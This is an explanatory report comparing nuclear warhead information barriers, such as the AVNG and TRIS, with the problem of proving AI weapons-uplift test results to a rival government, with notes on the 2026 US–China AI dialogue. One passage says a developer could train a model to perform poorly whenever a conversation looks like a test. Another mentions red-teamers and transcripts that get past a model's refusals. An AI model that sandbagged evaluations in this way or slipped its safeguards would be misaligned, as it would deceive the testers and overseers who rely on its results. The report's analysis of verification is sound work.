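# Nuclear warhead information barriers as a model for confirming AI weapons-uplift test results

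## Proving a finding to a rival without showing the evidence

An information barrier is a set of equipment and procedures that takes in sensitive measurements and releases only an agreed, non-sensitive answer, usually yes or no. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a civilian laboratory in the United States, proposed such a system in 1988. US weapons laboratories took up the work in the 1990s, and researchers in Russia, the United Kingdom, Norway and China later built their own versions. The systems were meant for arms control, to let an inspector from one country confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning anything about its design. No treaty has yet used such a device.

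AI testing now presents a similar problem. Governments and AI companies test whether a model makes it easier for people to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A state may want a rival government to believe the results but be unwilling to share the test, because its questions and answers are a partial guide to making the weapon. Whether the nuclear method would work for AI tests depends on who holds which secret and who would benefit from a false result.

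### The warhead inspector's problem

For decades, US–Russian treaties limited deployed strategic warheads, which inspectors counted indirectly through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carried them. Indirect counting would not be enough for a treaty that limited every warhead, including tactical and stored ones, because inspectors would have to determine whether a closed container holds what its owner declares. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, regard this as a new kind of challenge, because owners cannot reveal their highly classified warhead designs to international inspectors.

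A radiation detector would largely settle the question if secrecy did not matter. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays whose energies differ from isotope to isotope, and some of these rays pass through a container wall. But a full spectrum also contains clues to the exact composition of the material and to whatever lies between it and the detector, so the owner cannot let the inspector see the spectrum.

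The host is the party whose secret object or facility is being inspected, and the inspector is the party that wants to confirm the host's claim. When Russian officers visit an American storage bunker, the United States is the host and Russia is the inspector. The information barrier sits between them and might be a sealed box with a detector at one end and a green and a red lamp at the other.

One option is to light the green lamp when an item has an agreed attribute, meaning a property with a threshold that the device can check on that item alone. Yan and Glaser's example is "more than 2 kg of plutonium". The device estimates the mass, compares it with 2 kg and lights a lamp, and the inspector never learns whether the figure was 2.1 or 5 kg. The threshold itself need not reveal much, since the United States has already declassified the statement that, hypothetically, 4 kg of plutonium is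 enough for one explosive device. But 3 kg of plutonium in a tin would also pass, so the parties would agree on several attributes, chosen so that an object other than a warhead is unlikely to meet them all.

The alternative is a template, which is a stored measurement of a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. The device compares later items with the template. If the template holds the radiation "fingerprint" of one warhead, a match suggests that the next container holds another of the same type, and the parties don't have to agree on a mass. Yan and Glaser report a broad consensus that templates suit a regime with many items of one type, while attributes suit a mixed collection with features in common. Specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat. However, the template is itself a secret that somebody has to guard between inspections. An attribute device stores no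 such secret, and the parties can check it with an unclassified standard.

Templates also raise the initialization problem, the difficulty of showing that the first item entering a verification scheme is what the host says it is. If the host supplies a dummy as the reference item, every dummy of the same construction will match it, and the host can dismantle dummies while keeping its real warheads. One proposed remedy is to choose the reference item, sometimes called the "golden warhead", at random from the weapons on deployed missiles, because a state that relies on its missiles for deterrence has little reason to load them with dummies.

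Both parties then have to trust the box. Certification assures the host that the equipment will not leak the host's secrets. American engineers, for example, might open it up and look for a hidden transmitter. Authentication assures the inspector that the equipment gives accurate results and that nobody has rigged it. The Russians might put a plutonium source of known mass in front of the detector and see whether the right lamp comes on. These demands conflict. While the host is alone with the box, checking for leaks, it could make the green lamp come on for anything. An inspector who takes the box apart after a measurement might find secret data still inside.

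### What an AI uplift test produces

Uplift is how much using an AI model increases a person's ability to complete a weapons-relevant task, relative to a stated baseline such as internet access alone. If 20 out of 100 people complete a laboratory task with the internet, and 30 out of another 100 complete it with the internet and a model, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. If the numbers were 2 and 12, the difference would still be 10 points but the factor would be 6, so a limit on uplift is ambiguous unless the parties specify the measure. The baseline matters just as much, because this year's model may show hardly any uplift when the comparison group already has last year's.

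Question sets are the easiest kind of test to run. The tester asks the model a fixed list of questions, such as why a laboratory procedure failed, and compares its replies with an answer key. Anyone with the list can repeat the test on the next model in an afternoon. But a question set measures what the model knows, and a person with a knowledgeable model may still ask it the wrong questions or lack the practical skill to carry out its advice.

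In expert red-teaming, specialists pose as someone who wants a weapon. They hold long conversations with the model, follow up on its mistakes, try to get past its refusals, and then judge how much a real weapon-maker would have gained. This is closer to actual misuse, but the result depends heavily on the judgement of a few people, and two experts may read the same conversation differently.

Only trials with human participants measure uplift directly. The organizers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task and compare how many succeed. A biology trial with 153 novices took this form. Such trials are slow and expensive. For safety, the task is also usually a harmless substitute for the dangerous one, so people can disagree about what success at it means.

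A full result from any kind of test includes much more than a score. This table lists the parts a rival would need to check the finding, with invented examples.

| Part of the result | Example | What a rival could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Why did this culture of a dangerous virus fail to grow? | Which steps the tester thinks are hard; material for training a model to pass |
| Answers | The expert's diagnosis | The missing knowledge itself |
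| Model transcripts | The whole conversation that led to the diagnosis | Working instructions; wording that gets past the model's refusals |
| Scores | 80% on growing the virus, 20% on storing it | A map of the model's strengths and gaps |
| The tester's judgement of what matters | Most groups would give up at this step | What the tester's government knows about making the weapon |

A company may worry most about the transcripts, which show outsiders how to defeat its safeguards. A government laboratory that knows how real weapons work may worry most about the last row of the table, because a single remark about which errors are fatal could confirm something a rival's scientists had only guessed. Another reason to keep the questions secret is that, once released, they may end up in future models' training data, and a high score would then no longer mean much.

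### Three claims a state might want believed

**Claim A is "our model is below the agreed limit".** A state would make this claim to show that it is keeping a mutual promise, for instance never to deploy a model that raises a novice's chance of success by more than a fixed amount. The speaker holds the model weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. If its own testers ran the tests, it also holds the questions and transcripts. This arrangement is the closest to a warhead inspection, because the speaker is the host and holds nearly all the secrets.

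The side reporting the result also gains by lying, since a false "below" lets it keep using a model it promised to withdraw. It could present a weaker model than the one it runs, which is the initialization problem again. It could also train the model to answer poorly whenever a conversation looks like a test, or it could run the test badly. A low score may mean that the model cannot help or that the testers prompted it poorly, and the rival cannot tell which from a red or green lamp. The rival might insist on writing the questions itself, but then each side would have a secret to protect from the other.

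**Claim B is "our model gives uplift, and yours may soon".** The speaker is warning the rival to take precautions before building an equivalent model. The speaker again holds the weights and the test. It gains by lying if exaggerating the danger would persuade the rival to slow down, or if it wants to look further ahead than it is. A rival government will immediately think of both possibilities.

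Still, the first half of claim B is harder to fake than claim A, provided the rival chooses the questions. A model can easily perform below its ability but cannot display an ability it lacks, though the rival would have to rule out a human expert typing the replies or a developer who had seen the questions in advance. The second half, "Yours may soon", is a forecast about the rival's models, so testing the speaker's model cannot confirm it. The rival could test its own models for the same danger if it knew which tasks to try, but the speaker wants to keep the list of tasks secret.

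**Claim C is "your openly released model gives uplift".** Anybody can download the weights of an openly released model, so the object under test is not secret. Both governments can download the same file and check that their copies are identical, which removes most of the initialization problem. They would still have to agree whether the claim is about the model as released or the model after somebody has retrained it to stop refusing.

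The accuser keeps the test secret, so in nuclear vocabulary it is the host, even though the model belongs to the other side. The accuser gains by lying if a false alarm would damage a competitor's product or justify trade restrictions. The accused state has a motive to deny a true finding, because admitting it would mean admitting that it had released a dangerous model it could not recall. Without seeing the test questions, the accused state cannot tell an honest accusation from a commercially motivated one.

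### The US–China dialogue

Claims like these are now most likely to be made in a dialogue between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. After a three-day summit in Washington, the two governments announced on 26 September 2026 that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) traces the idea of an AI dialogue to a leaders' meeting in 2023, which led to a single round of talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024 on technological risk and global governance. The September 2026 talks were instead held under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, and were the first on AI to be held that way, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

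The incident channel may not cover test results. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists help with building bioweapons among the shared concerns, but quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and suggests a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash as candidates. Each of these would be reported after it happened, whereas claim B concerns something that has not happened yet and claim A amounts to a report that nothing is wrong. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, told VOA he thought both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling each other. He added that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, which is the problem information barriers address.

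The dialogue is more promising, at least on paper. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview from a commentary account tied to China's state broadcaster, listed a common grading of AI risks first among the possible topics for November, starting with what counts as a "major risk". Claim A needs such a definition, because without one there is no agreed limit for a model to be below. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", in remarks carried by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would cover methods, so the two governments could compare how they recruit novices or choose a baseline without disclosing any scores.

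Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this understanding ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In the same round of remarks, covered by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks. This resembles claim C, but it concerns hacking, and the article mentions no test behind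 it.

It is unclear whether the separate November round took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, states that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. It names Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the leaders of the September talks. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary of 24 November by Gilad Abiri, still described the meeting as planned for that month and proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. News searches with results up to 4 December found no account of the meeting or report that either government had shown the other an uplift result.

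## Attribute measurement in US and Russian laboratories

### Neutron counts under the INF Treaty and New START

Treaty inspectors have used radiation detectors since 1989, though to answer simpler questions than whether an object is a warhead. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, which had a longer range and a single warhead. The Soviet Union wanted to convert some SS-20 bases to the SS-25, and American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20.

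According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the two sides settled on counting neutrons. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one base of each type and measured the fast neutrons from the canisters, while Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. Inspectors compared later readings with these benchmarks, and the host had to open any canister whose reading differed by more than 50%. Inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, regardless of its reading.

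This arrangement needed no information barrier. Both sides recorded the neutron data, presumably because a count taken outside a canister reveals little about the warhead inside. Besides using the detector, inspectors could look into an open canister and see which missile it held, a backup that warhead inspectors do not have.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, designed the detectors. Inspectors later reused them under the START and New START treaties to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*. When Sandia built a replacement for the ageing equipment, Russian specialists examined it for 30 days as part of New START's approval process. New START expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate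 Military AI Risks*).

### Why a warhead is harder to confirm

A neutron count cannot show that an object is a warhead, because a small amount of californium-252, which laboratories use to calibrate detectors, also emits neutrons. To rule out such a source, the inspector needs to know which material is in the container and how much, but Russia classifies both the isotopic composition and the mass of its weapons plutonium. By the late 1990s it was clear that neither country was willing to exchange classified technical data, and Bukharin explains in *Russian and US technology development* that this made technical workarounds more important.

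Secrecy also makes the measurement less reliable. An analyst measuring a radioactive sample usually knows its rough shape and packaging, and can calibrate the detector on similar samples. The warhead inspector has neither advantage, as Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) point out in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*. The best calibration samples would come from the host's stock of weapon parts. But the inspector could not check those samples independently without learning the secrets the barrier protects, according to Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*.

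### From radiation to a green lamp

A typical attribute system first measures the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Weapons plutonium is mostly plutonium-239 with a little plutonium-240, while plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel contains much more plutonium-240. A germanium detector sorts the incoming gamma rays by energy, measured in kiloelectronvolts (keV). Plutonium-240 produces a peak at 642.4 keV, between plutonium-239 peaks at 640.0 and 645.9 keV, and software separates the overlapping peaks and calculates the ratio. Since these gamma rays have almost the same energy, a container wall weakens them about equally and barely changes the ratio. Lower-energy gamma rays are less useful because shielding absorbs them more easily. Göttsche and Kirchner calculate that 0.3 mm of lead stops half the gamma rays at 150 keV, while at 600 keV it takes 5.2 mm.

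A neutron counter measures the plutonium's mass. Plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously, and each split releases about two neutrons at almost the same moment. The counter surrounds the container with tubes of helium-3 gas set in polyethylene. Whenever a neutron arrives, the electronics open a window of typically 32 to 64 microseconds and count the others that arrive within it. To correct for neutrons that arrive together by chance, they also count neutrons in windows opened at random times and subtract that number.

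Some of the neutrons instead come from chain fission, in which a neutron from one fission splits a plutonium-239 nucleus. If the plutonium is an oxide, alpha particles also knock neutrons out of the oxygen. The software therefore uses the measured rates of single neutrons, pairs and triplets to solve three equations for the spontaneous fission rate, the amount of chain fission and the contribution from oxide. The spontaneous fission rate gives the mass of plutonium-240, and the isotope ratio converts that into the total mass of plutonium.

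In an example with invented readings, suppose the gamma analysis gives a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of 0.06. Ignoring the minor isotopes, plutonium-240 then makes up 0.06 ÷ 1.06, or 5.7%, of the plutonium. A gram of plutonium-240 undergoes about 472 spontaneous fissions per second, so if the neutron analysis gives 80,000 per second, the item contains about 169 g of plutonium-240 and about 3.0 kg of plutonium in total. If the minimum mass is 2 kg and the maximum ratio is 0.1, the item passes both tests, and the inspector sees two green lamps but none of these numbers. With a ratio of 0.25, the same fission rate would imply only about 0.85 kg of plutonium, and both lamps would be red.

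The machine holds classified data until the lamps light. Langner and colleagues, a team from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describe how to contain it. The computers have no hard drives and keep all measurements in memory that is erased when the power goes off. The software runs from read-only chips, operators can only press simple switches, and shielding blocks stray electromagnetic signals. A separate circuit, the "security watchdog", controls the power and cuts it if somebody opens the enclosure during a classified measurement, erasing the data.

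### The Los Alamos demonstration of August 2000

The United States wanted such a machine because it was helping to build a store at Mayak, in Russia, for up to 34 tons of weapon-grade plutonium, and Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons. On 16 August 2000, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory in New Mexico, measured a real pit, the plutonium core of a weapon, in front of a delegation of Russian officials. The machine tested the pit for six attributes.

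| Attribute | Test | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Characteristic gamma peaks stand out from the background | Some other radioactive source |
| Isotope ratio | Plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 | Plutonium from power-reactor fuel |
| Mass | More than 500 g | A small sample |
| Age | Older than 1 January 1997 | Newly produced plutonium |
| No oxide | The neutron and gamma signs of oxide do not both appear | Powder instead of weapon metal |
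| Symmetry | No bank of neutron detectors more than 15% from the average of all eight | Scrap or loose pieces |

The mass threshold reveals nothing new, because the United States had already said publicly that every American pit containing plutonium has at least 500 g of it.

Before measuring the pit, the Americans measured two unclassified objects with the full readings on display: a lopsided stack of plutonium plates with a high plutonium-240 content, and 1.5 kg of plutonium oxide. They then switched to secure operation, in which only the lamps show results, and measured the pit. Afterwards the Russians chose one of the unclassified objects, the oxide, for a second run in secure operation, to see whether the lamps showed the same results as before. The Americans also showed that an attempt to breach the barrier shut the system down, and let the visitors examine the equipment.

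*The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, a Los Alamos paper, reports that the pit had the declared weapon-grade characteristics and that no classified information escaped. This is good evidence that a barrier can work on a real weapon part, but weaker evidence that a rival should trust one, because the host built and ran the machine and the programme did not test it on an object made to fool it.

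### The AVNG and the Trilateral Initiative

Russia built its own attribute-measurement machine after joining the United States and the IAEA, which normally inspects civilian nuclear material, in the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. The initiative aimed to develop a verification system for weapon-origin material that either country had released from its defence programmes, according to a joint statement issued by the IAEA (2000). *Instrument recommendations for trilat attribute verification technology* (Nicholas, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) records that American experts recommended measuring unclassified attributes. The three parties agreed to measure the material's presence, isotope ratio and mass, but in 2001 they had not yet set the mass threshold.

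The Initiative ended in 2002 with the machine, called the AVNG, unfinished. According to Yan and Glaser, the two governments approved its completion under a separate agreement on warhead safety and security. The Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF, in the closed city of Sarov, built the AVNG under contract with Los Alamos. The finished machine had three lamps, which showed whether plutonium was present, whether its mass was above 2 kg and whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1.

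The AVNG works in two modes. In secure mode, the default, its lamps are the only output, and nobody can attach a monitor or printer. In open mode it also displays the raw data, so the inspector can put in a piece of plutonium of known mass and composition and check the whole calculation. The inspector can then measure the same piece in secure mode. If the lamps match the open-mode result, there is some reason to believe that the machine will also report correctly on a classified object, for which no other check is available.

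This reasoning fails if the machine behaves differently when the object is classified. For example, a rigged machine could measure test pieces correctly and show green for everything else. The designers therefore kept the watchdog and its switches separate from the measuring electronics, which receive no signal about the mode. An inspector still has to confirm that the builders followed that design. *AVNG authentication features*, another Los Alamos paper, lists techniques for the inspector that include understanding the design and implementation, and measuring items in random order.

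In June 2009 VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG to American and Russian observers over three days. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues) describes plutonium test pieces in storage containers with grooves cut into their sides. The AVNG recognized a grooved container as unclassified and allowed open mode. A 1 kg piece with a ratio of 0.07 was expected to fail only on mass, a 3.5 kg piece with the same ratio to pass everything, and a 1 kg piece with a ratio of 0.25 to fail on both mass and ratio. The operators also tested an "imitator", which emitted neutrons and a wide range of gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lamps showed the correct result each time.

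On the last day, the operators filled in the groove on one container so that the AVNG would treat a known object as classified, then repeated the measurement in secure mode. The lamps again showed the correct result. This bears directly on the worry about a rigged machine, but the test used only one object, and the operators knew which one it was. They then opened the electronics room during a classified run, opened the neutron counter during another measurement, pressed the emergency stop and cut the mains supply. Each time, the computers shut down in a controlled way and the system powered off.

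The American observers saw none of this directly because the AVNG was in a secure area. They sat in a conference room with a telephone and watched a video each afternoon. To check that the video was new, they handed over an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. They also telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera. These checks provided good evidence of when the video was recorded but none about what was inside the electronics cabinet.

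Secure mode makes it hard for even an honest builder to diagnose faults. Langner and colleagues report that two earlier American prototypes, one of them the Los Alamos machine of 2000, had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, and that engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because secure mode displayed no diagnostic information. They considered giving the host a private display of error codes, but the inspector would then need another device to ensure that the host could not use the display to alter the machine.

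### Shop-bought parts and a Chinese system

Later American designers tried to make the parts harder to rig. The Next Generation Attribute Measurement System, which US laboratories built between 2005 and 2008, used commercial hardware and software together with what Yan and Glaser call blind buying and random selection. In blind buying, the seller does not know what the part is for and so has no reason to tamper with it. In random selection, the parties might buy ten identical circuit boards and let the inspector randomly choose one to install in the machine and others to take home and dismantle. A host that had rigged only one board would probably fail to get it installed, and the inspector would probably catch a host that had rigged them all.

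The designers also replaced a battery-powered clock, which the machine would otherwise have needed to work out the plutonium's age, with two weak radioactive sources mounted on the detector. One source decays quickly and the other slowly, so their relative strength shows how much time has passed. This leaves one less electronic part to check.

British and Norwegian engineers tried to design a barrier jointly, and a third-generation American design added measurements of uranium and high explosive. Uranium is much harder to measure than plutonium. Its strongest useful gamma line, at 185.7 keV, barely gets through a container, and uranium emits about 100,000 times fewer neutrons per gram than plutonium-240. So the machine has to fire neutrons into the object and count the fissions they cause, but the number of neutrons that reach the uranium depends on the hidden contents. In 2014 Göttsche and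 Kirchner thought reliable uranium measurement was still at an early stage.

In 2011 the Institute of Nuclear Physics and Chemistry, part of the Chinese nuclear weapons laboratory, completed its own machine for measuring six plutonium attributes behind an information barrier. Yan and Glaser describe it as functionally similar to the Los Alamos machine, with an added gamma measurement of symmetry and a mechanism that adjusts the item's position. Yan works at the institute, so this is an insider's description, and the two report no demonstration to foreign inspectors. By 2011, weapons laboratories in the United States, Russia and China had all built machines on the same principle.

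### What the lamps can get wrong

The mass estimate is the weakest part of the measurement. The neutron equations assume that a neutron is equally likely to cause a fission anywhere in the plutonium, and that the detector is equally likely to detect it wherever it starts. Neither assumption holds exactly for a real object, and the size of the error depends on a shape that the inspector may not know. Göttsche and Kirchner simulated a 2 kg ball of plutonium inside a standard storage container and found that the container raised the neutron count by 33%. The packing slowed the neutrons to energies that this detector picked up more easily, and it reflected some back into the plutonium, where they caused further fissions. If the mass estimate rose by the same proportion, 1.6 kg of plutonium would be measured as 2.1 kg and pass a 2 kg test.

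Gamma rays alone give an even poorer estimate, because plutonium absorbs its own radiation and the detector picks up mainly what comes from the surface. A portable system built by Sandia with only a germanium detector estimated the mass of a solid ball containing 2,230 g of plutonium-239 at 290 g. A threshold low enough for this ball to pass would also let much smaller objects pass. The same effect could distort the isotope ratio, since an outer layer of weapon-grade plutonium might hide lower-grade material underneath.

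The host could reduce these errors by disclosing the container's design or by letting the inspector calibrate the detector with an empty container in place. This is reasonable for a single component in a storage can. For a complete warhead, however, the surrounding material is itself part of the secret design, and Göttsche and Kirchner conclude that none of the quantitative attribute measurements is robust without sufficient information about shielding.

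Even a perfect measurement would pass some objects that are not warheads. The 3.5 kg test piece at Sarov, a laboratory standard that had never been part of a weapon, lit all three green lamps. The AVNG worked correctly, because the piece had all three attributes. A host would need a little over 2 kg of weapon-grade plutonium for each such dummy it presented for dismantlement, but the 34 tons intended for Mayak would be enough for nearly 17,000. Checks on symmetry and oxide make a dummy harder to build, and comparison with a template makes it harder still.

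### Why Mayak did not use the method

The Mayak store was the obvious first site for an attribute system. The Los Alamos demonstration was done with Mayak in mind, and the AVNG work was meant to lead to an instrument that inspectors could use there. But Russia eventually decided to store only plutonium from pits that it had first converted into unclassified forms. As Yan and Glaser note, inspectors then could not verify whether the material had come from warheads, and nobody used attribute measurement on warhead components at the site.

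Conversion left nothing secret to protect, so inspectors no longer needed a barrier. It also removed the evidence that Congress had asked for, because an inspector can weigh a plain lump of weapon-grade plutonium with ordinary instruments but cannot tell whether it came from a warhead or straight from a production plant. Russia never presented a classified object to the attribute machines at Mayak, so they did not fail a test there. VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG in 2009, seven years after the end of the Initiative it was conceived for.

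### Confirming that a warhead is absent

Lepowsky, Jeon and Glaser (2021), in *The Absent-Minded Inspector*, propose avoiding the problem by returning to the kind of question New START inspectors asked. Under a treaty that caps the total number of warheads, the host would declare which containers hold warheads, and the inspector would accept those declarations without measuring anything. The inspector would check only that the other containers hold no warheads. A host that declared a dummy as a warhead would just use up part of its own allowance. To gain from cheating, it would have to hide a warhead among the undeclared containers, which the inspector can check.

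An honest host never has to put a warhead in front of a detector, so the information barrier can be simple or perhaps unnecessary. The neutron detectors used under New START would miss a weapon made only of uranium, so Lepowsky and colleagues use gamma rays. These are easier to block, and a dishonest host might line a container with lead. The inspector therefore measures the background, calibrates the detector and records the strength of a caesium-137 source. The inspector then measures the same source through the closed container to find how much shielding is inside. Finally, the inspector removes the source and measures the container alone.

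The device reports an anomaly, confirmed absence or an inconclusive result. The result is inconclusive when the shielding is too thick to rule out a weapon. The detection limit comes from a standard statistical formula, set for a 99% chance of detection and a 1% chance of a false alarm. In the energy range used for plutonium, the laboratory background was 2.95 counts per second, or 1,770 in ten minutes. A hidden object would have to add about 280 counts in that time to reach the detection limit.

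The prototype uses a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, with a commercially available detector, so both sides could build copies and choose between them at random. In simulations with half an inch of lead, it would detect a shell containing 1 kg of weapon-grade plutonium in 0.03 seconds. Detecting a shell containing 4 kg of highly enriched uranium would take 1,046 seconds, longer than the ten minutes allowed, although the simulated inspection still flagged it. The laboratory trial used weak barium and cobalt sources instead of plutonium and uranium, so the evidence for real weapon materials comes from simulation.

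Diplomats and inspectors already have experience with absence checks. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes a field exercise run by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The exercise imagined an agreement to remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites linked to certain military bases. Inspectors had to confirm that the items found there were non-nuclear, following procedures modelled partly on New START. Absence checks suit an agreement of that kind, or a cap on total numbers. Under a treaty that requires states to dismantle warheads, a host would gain from declaring dummies as warheads, so the inspector would again need evidence that a declared item is real.

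## Template matching at the Pantex weapons plant

A template system compares an item with a reference item and reports only whether the two look alike. It does not report whether the item contains plutonium, or how much. If the reference item were a drum of uranium ore, the system would correctly report a match for a second drum of the same ore.

This lets the device use evidence that an attribute system cannot. *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (Kane, Lemley and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of the size of a weapon's plutonium component. An attribute system would require the two governments to agree on a range of acceptable sizes. A range wide enough to cover every design would let many fakes through, and a usefully narrow one would be classified. With a template, the size stays inside the machine and the governments negotiate only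 the rule for comparing two measurements. The rule can be strict because each type of weapon has its own template. A detector moved along the container could also compare the positions of the parts inside, so a fake would need the right layout as well as the right radiation.

### From CIVET to TRIS

In 1988, Brookhaven proposed the Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology, or CIVET. *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (Sastre, 1988) begins with an imaginary inspector who may examine a missile freely, then sends colleagues a single yes or no and forgets the visit. CIVET replaces this inspector with a nearly obsolete personal computer that has no hard disk and loads its software from read-only floppy drives. Every measurement takes the same time, because stopping early for a strong source would reveal its strength.

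Sastre also proposed that the host have sole custody of the machine before the measurement, so that it can search for hidden transmitters, and that the inspector take the machine home afterwards and take it apart to look for tampering. The host goes first because it can never recover a leaked design, whereas a false count of warheads on a few missiles does little harm if the inspector discovers it within days. This reasoning suits missile inspections, which inspectors can repeat, better than warhead dismantlement, where the host may have taken the item apart by the time the inspector finds the tampering.

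A template also requires a stored measurement, and Sastre's machine was designed to store nothing. Sandia addressed this in the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), built between 1999 and 2001. TRIS uses a sodium-iodide detector, which is cheap and robust but blurs neighbouring gamma lines together. The blurring is a disadvantage for measuring isotopes but matters less for comparing overall patterns, and it means the machine collects less detail about the weapon.

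*Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes two identical small computers in a welded steel case, separated by a steel plate. The "red" computer handles the secret spectrum, and the "black" one runs the keypad and display. They communicate by light through pinholes in the plate. Once secret data are present, only whole numbers can pass, each standing for a fixed message such as a result or an error.

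The inspector scans the case with an electromagnetic scanner for about ten minutes to check that nobody has opened or replaced it. The metal in the welds has a random crystal pattern that identifies the case, and the scan also shows any hole. To check the software, the inspector enters a number, and each computer uses it to calculate a hash of its own programs. A hash is a fixed-length string that a standard procedure calculates from data, and even a small change in the data changes the string. The inspector compares the result with the hash from an identical machine whose software is known to be correct.

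### Comparing two spectra

TRIS reduces the gamma spectrum to 16 numbers, each a count of the gamma rays in one energy group. (The 2001 paper gives 17 channels, probably because one group combines two separate ranges.) Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, lists the groups and how far each may vary between genuine items. The comparison leaves out two groups, one because a slight calibration error would distort it and the other because it contains a uranium-237 line whose strength varies between plutonium items. The group around uranium-235's main line may vary by 1%, while the group containing americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages, may vary by 20%.

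For each group, the machine subtracts the template count from the new count and divides the difference by the expected uncertainty. This uncertainty combines random variation in the counts with the allowance for differences between genuine items. The machine squares each result and, in effect, averages them. Statisticians call the average the reduced chi-square:

χ²ᵣ = (1/n) × Σ [(new count − template count) / uncertainty]²

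Here n is the number of groups. Chance alone would give a value of about 1, and TRIS confirms an item if the value is below 4. An invented example with four groups shows a match and a mismatch.

| Group | Template | Uncertainty | Item A | Squared result | Item B | Squared result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 200 | 10,100 | 0.25 | 10,400 | 4 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 100 | 3,900 | 1 | 3,500 | 25 |
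| 3 | 2,500 | 80 | 2,540 | 0.25 | 2,660 | 4 |
| 4 | 900 | 50 | 875 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Average | | | | 0.44 | | 9.25 |

Item A passes and item B fails, mainly because of group 2. B might contain less of one isotope or have a thicker casing, but the inspector sees only that the machine did not confirm it. A limit below 4 would catch subtler fakes but also reject more genuine warheads. The right limit depends on how much genuine warheads of the same type vary, which engineers can learn only by measuring many of them.

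### Results at Pantex and Oak Ridge

The United States assembles and dismantles its nuclear weapons at the Pantex plant in Texas. Since 1994 Pantex has used an earlier Sandia system to confirm the identity of pits in closed containers. This record shows that the method works in routine use, but Pantex was checking its own stock and did not have to convince a foreign inspector.

*Interim Technical Report on Radiation Signatures for Monitoring Nuclear-Warhead Dismantlement* (1997), from the US weapons laboratories, describes a harder trial in a Pantex hallway. Workers moved weapons and parts past a fixed detector at about 4 miles per hour, which allowed only a few seconds of measurement. The analysts chose one reading of each type as a reference and compared the other readings with these references. Readings agreed very well within a type and relatively poorly between types. The report gives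 no error rates.

A later demonstration at Pantex included three systems: CIVET, a forerunner of TRIS called the Radiation Identification System, and an Oak Ridge instrument. *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) reports that different types of weapons and components were clearly distinguishable but that it was very difficult to identify an individual item. A host could therefore present one genuine warhead several times and get a match each time, so inspectors would also need tags or seals. The Radiation Identification System ran on a laptop and had no protection against tampering. TRIS was also tested at Pantex, where, according to Yan and Glaser, it reliably identified several types of weapons and components, including pits and canned subassemblies, the sealed units that hold a thermonuclear weapon's second stage.

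Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee developed its instrument, the Nuclear Materials Identification System, partly because uranium's own gamma rays are weak. Operators place a californium-252 source beside the object and record the exact time of each fission in the source. Detectors then record when neutrons and gamma rays arrive. Some neutrons pass straight through, while others arrive later because they scattered inside the object or came from fissions in its uranium or plutonium. The pattern of arrival times serves as the template. Yan and Glaser report that the instrument correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components in a blind experiment, but that nobody appears to have combined it with an information barrier.

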